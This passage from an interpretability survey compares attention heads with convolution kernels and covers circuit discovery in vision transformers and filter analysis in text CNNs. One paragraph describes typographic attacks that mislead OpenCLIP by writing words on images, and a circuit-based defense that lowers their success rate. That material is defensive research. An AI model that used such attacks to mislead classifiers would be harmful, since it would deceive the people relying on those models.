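score = −α ‖δ − Δ‖²

Here δ is the displacement from the attending pixel to another pixel, Δ is the displacement assigned to the head, and α sets how sharply the head focuses. The score is highest where δ equals Δ. On a large image, away from the edges, the pixel at displacement Δ receives 0.32 of the head's attention when α = 1, 0.97 when α = 5 and 0.9998 when α = 10. The head's OV matrix then holds the kernel weights for that displacement, for every pair of input and output channels.

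To see whether training produces such heads, Cordonnier and colleagues trained models with six attention layers of nine heads each on CIFAR-10, enough heads per layer for a 3 by 3 kernel. They compared three versions:

| How heads choose where to attend | Accuracy | What the heads learned |
|---|---|---|
| By position, using the formula above | 93.8% | A grid around each pixel, tight in the first two layers and wider in later ones |
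| By position, with a learned encoding | 91.8% | Some heads in the first layers pick out single pixels, others attend to symmetric or distant patterns |
| By position and content | 87.1% | Some heads in layers 2 and 3 keep a fixed displacement, others follow content |

A small convolutional network also scored 93.8%. In the last version, the closest to an ordinary vision transformer, only some heads behaved like kernel entries. The researchers identified these heads by averaging attention patterns over 100 test images, which can hide variation between images. They note that their theorem extends to sequences such as text, but they did not test whether language models learn such layers.

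Reproducing a full kernel does not seem necessary either. In a variant where heads could attend to stretched regions, removing 15 degenerate-looking heads out of 54 left most layers with too few heads for a 3 by 3 kernel, but accuracy recovered after a little more training.

### Reading such heads like kernels

When heads attend purely by position, a reader can recover the kernel exactly. For input feature a and output feature b,

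K(δ, a → b) = Σ_h A_h(δ) w_h(a → b)

where A_h(δ) is the share that head h gives to displacement δ, and w_h is its OV weight from a to b. Suppose one head attends a step to the left with an OV weight of 3 and another a step to the right with a weight of −1. If both focus perfectly, the kernel is (3, 0, −1). If each gives its target 0.8 and the current position 0.2, the kernel is (2.4, 0.4, −0.8).

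Voss and colleagues used the same form to approximate the weights into an InceptionV1 neuron, with a few spatial maps that each multiply a mixture of channels. A layer of positional heads is therefore a convolution that the model already stores in factored form. *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) makes a related comparison for language models, where a head uses the same position weights for every channel. The factored form explains why K² heads are necessary. Li and colleagues show that each head adds one spatial map times one mixture, so fewer than 25 heads cannot produce every 5 by 5 kernel when there are at least 25 input channels.

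The reading fails when a head follows content, because its attention shares then vary from image to image. Heads in trained models usually mix position and content, so a reader has to find out how much of each head's score comes from position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each head's query-key matrix into 64 independent directions and estimates how much each contributes to interactions between positions, between contents, or between position and content. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, a few directions account for most of the interaction. The estimates use the queries and keys of actual images, so this check relies on activations even when the resulting kernel would not.

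Li and colleagues extend the theorem to patch inputs and show that nine heads are enough for any kernel less than twice as wide as a patch. Such a kernel reaches only a patch and its eight neighbours, and each head can fetch one whole patch. Nine is also the minimum number of heads, and a common vision transformer has 12 per layer, which would be enough.

But the kernel is much harder to see in that layer. With a 5 by 5 kernel and 16-pixel patches, each of the 256 pixels in an output patch needs its own copy of the 25 weights. For a single pair of channels, the output matrix would hold 6,400 nonzero weights among 589,824 entries. Training does not keep the 256 copies equal, because the model shares weights between patches but not within them. Reading such a layer feature by feature would show a 3 by 3 grid of patches, while the finer arrangement would remain inside the features.

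The construction also assumes two things that ordinary vision transformers lack. First, each head must be able to carry a patch's entire vector, but in a common design the vectors have 768 numbers and each head carries 64. Second, the attention score must have a position term separate from the content. Li and colleagues state that their proof does not apply to models that only add positions to the patch vectors at the start, because position and content are then mixed in every score.

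### Circuits made of heads

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applied the language-model method of patching connections to vision transformers, adapting the automated search ACDC to a standard vision transformer and to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Patching requires a second input, which for a language model can be made by swapping a name in a sentence. An object in a photograph covers many image patches, so the researchers used pictures in which software had replaced the object with plausible background.

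For each class, the search tries replacing the value of every connection between heads and MLP layers with its value from the altered picture, and drops the connections where this makes little difference. On the standard model, circuits with under 10% of the connections classified images of the class almost perfectly. The best approximate method, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. But the test used only images of the target class, so a circuit that named that class for every image would also pass. However, the researchers report that combining the circuits of two classes could distinguish between them without further training.

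Circuits for related classes were more alike. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. Separate searches for the same class with different images agreed on 60 to 80% of the connections that appeared in either circuit. Żukowska and colleagues think the model has several partly overlapping ways of recognising a class, as others have proposed for language models.

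They also used a circuit to defend OpenCLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture and the model names the word instead of the object. Weakening the attack's signal along the circuit's connections reduced the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. Accuracy on normal photographs fell from 57.0% to 55.8%.

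To limit computation, the search gives all the heads in a layer one shared input. The resulting graph therefore can't distinguish a signal that changes where a head attends (the QK circuit) from one that changes what it moves (the OV circuit). It also shows which heads matter but not what they carry, while the residual replacement model includes features but leaves out the heads. A circuit with both heads and features at every position would be closer to what Kamath and colleagues built for language models, but with hundreds of tokens per image instead of a few dozen. Other studies attach text descriptions to individual heads or trace concepts across layers, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes this area as "still emerging".

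### Convolution applied to text

The opposite comparison keeps text as the input and replaces attention with convolution. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) studies small networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each word becomes a vector of 50 numbers. A filter, the paper's term for a kernel that covers all 50 numbers, spans two to four neighbouring words and moves along the text. The network keeps only each filter's highest score in the review (max pooling). A ReLU and a final linear layer turn these scores into a classification.

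A filter over three words consists of three slots, each with 50 weights, and its score is the sum of the three slot scores. Multiplying each slot by the vector of every word in the vocabulary therefore shows which words score highest in that slot, without running the network on any text. The slots always apply to neighbouring words, so the filter has no equivalent of the QK circuit, which determines where an attention head attends.

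These lists are exact but can mislead. Jacovi and colleagues compared them with the highest-scoring phrases in real reviews of electronic products:

| Best phrase in real reviews | Score | Best word for each slot | Score if they occurred together |
|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 7.31 | poorly, displaying, landfill | 10.28 |
| still working perfect | 6.42 | saves, delight, invaluable | 9.00 |
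| a mediocre product | 6.91 | began, mediocre, product | 8.42 |

On average, the best real phrase scored 30% below the best possible combination. Many of the top words for a slot never appear in a high-scoring phrase, so their large scores are harmless and persist, like interference weights in language models. A filter can also detect several families of real phrases. For example, one responds strongly to "still working perfect" and also responds to "works as good", which gets its score from a different slot. Some filters have negative weights that suppress negated versions of the phrases they detect.

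Max pooling also makes a phrase's effect depend on the rest of the text, as softmax does for a token. A phrase counts only if no other phrase in the review gets a higher score from the same filter. Even the top-scoring phrase may not matter, because each filter passes one on however low its score. Jacovi and colleagues set a threshold for each filter by checking which scores went with the network's predictions. They could then discard about 44% of the top-scoring phrases without losing accuracy. The weights are enough to calculate each phrase's score, but finding the thresholds required real reviews.

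These networks have a single convolutional layer, so the inputs to every filter are words, which need no labels. A second layer would take the first layer's filter outputs as its inputs, so anyone interpreting it would first have to label filters that respond to several kinds of phrase.
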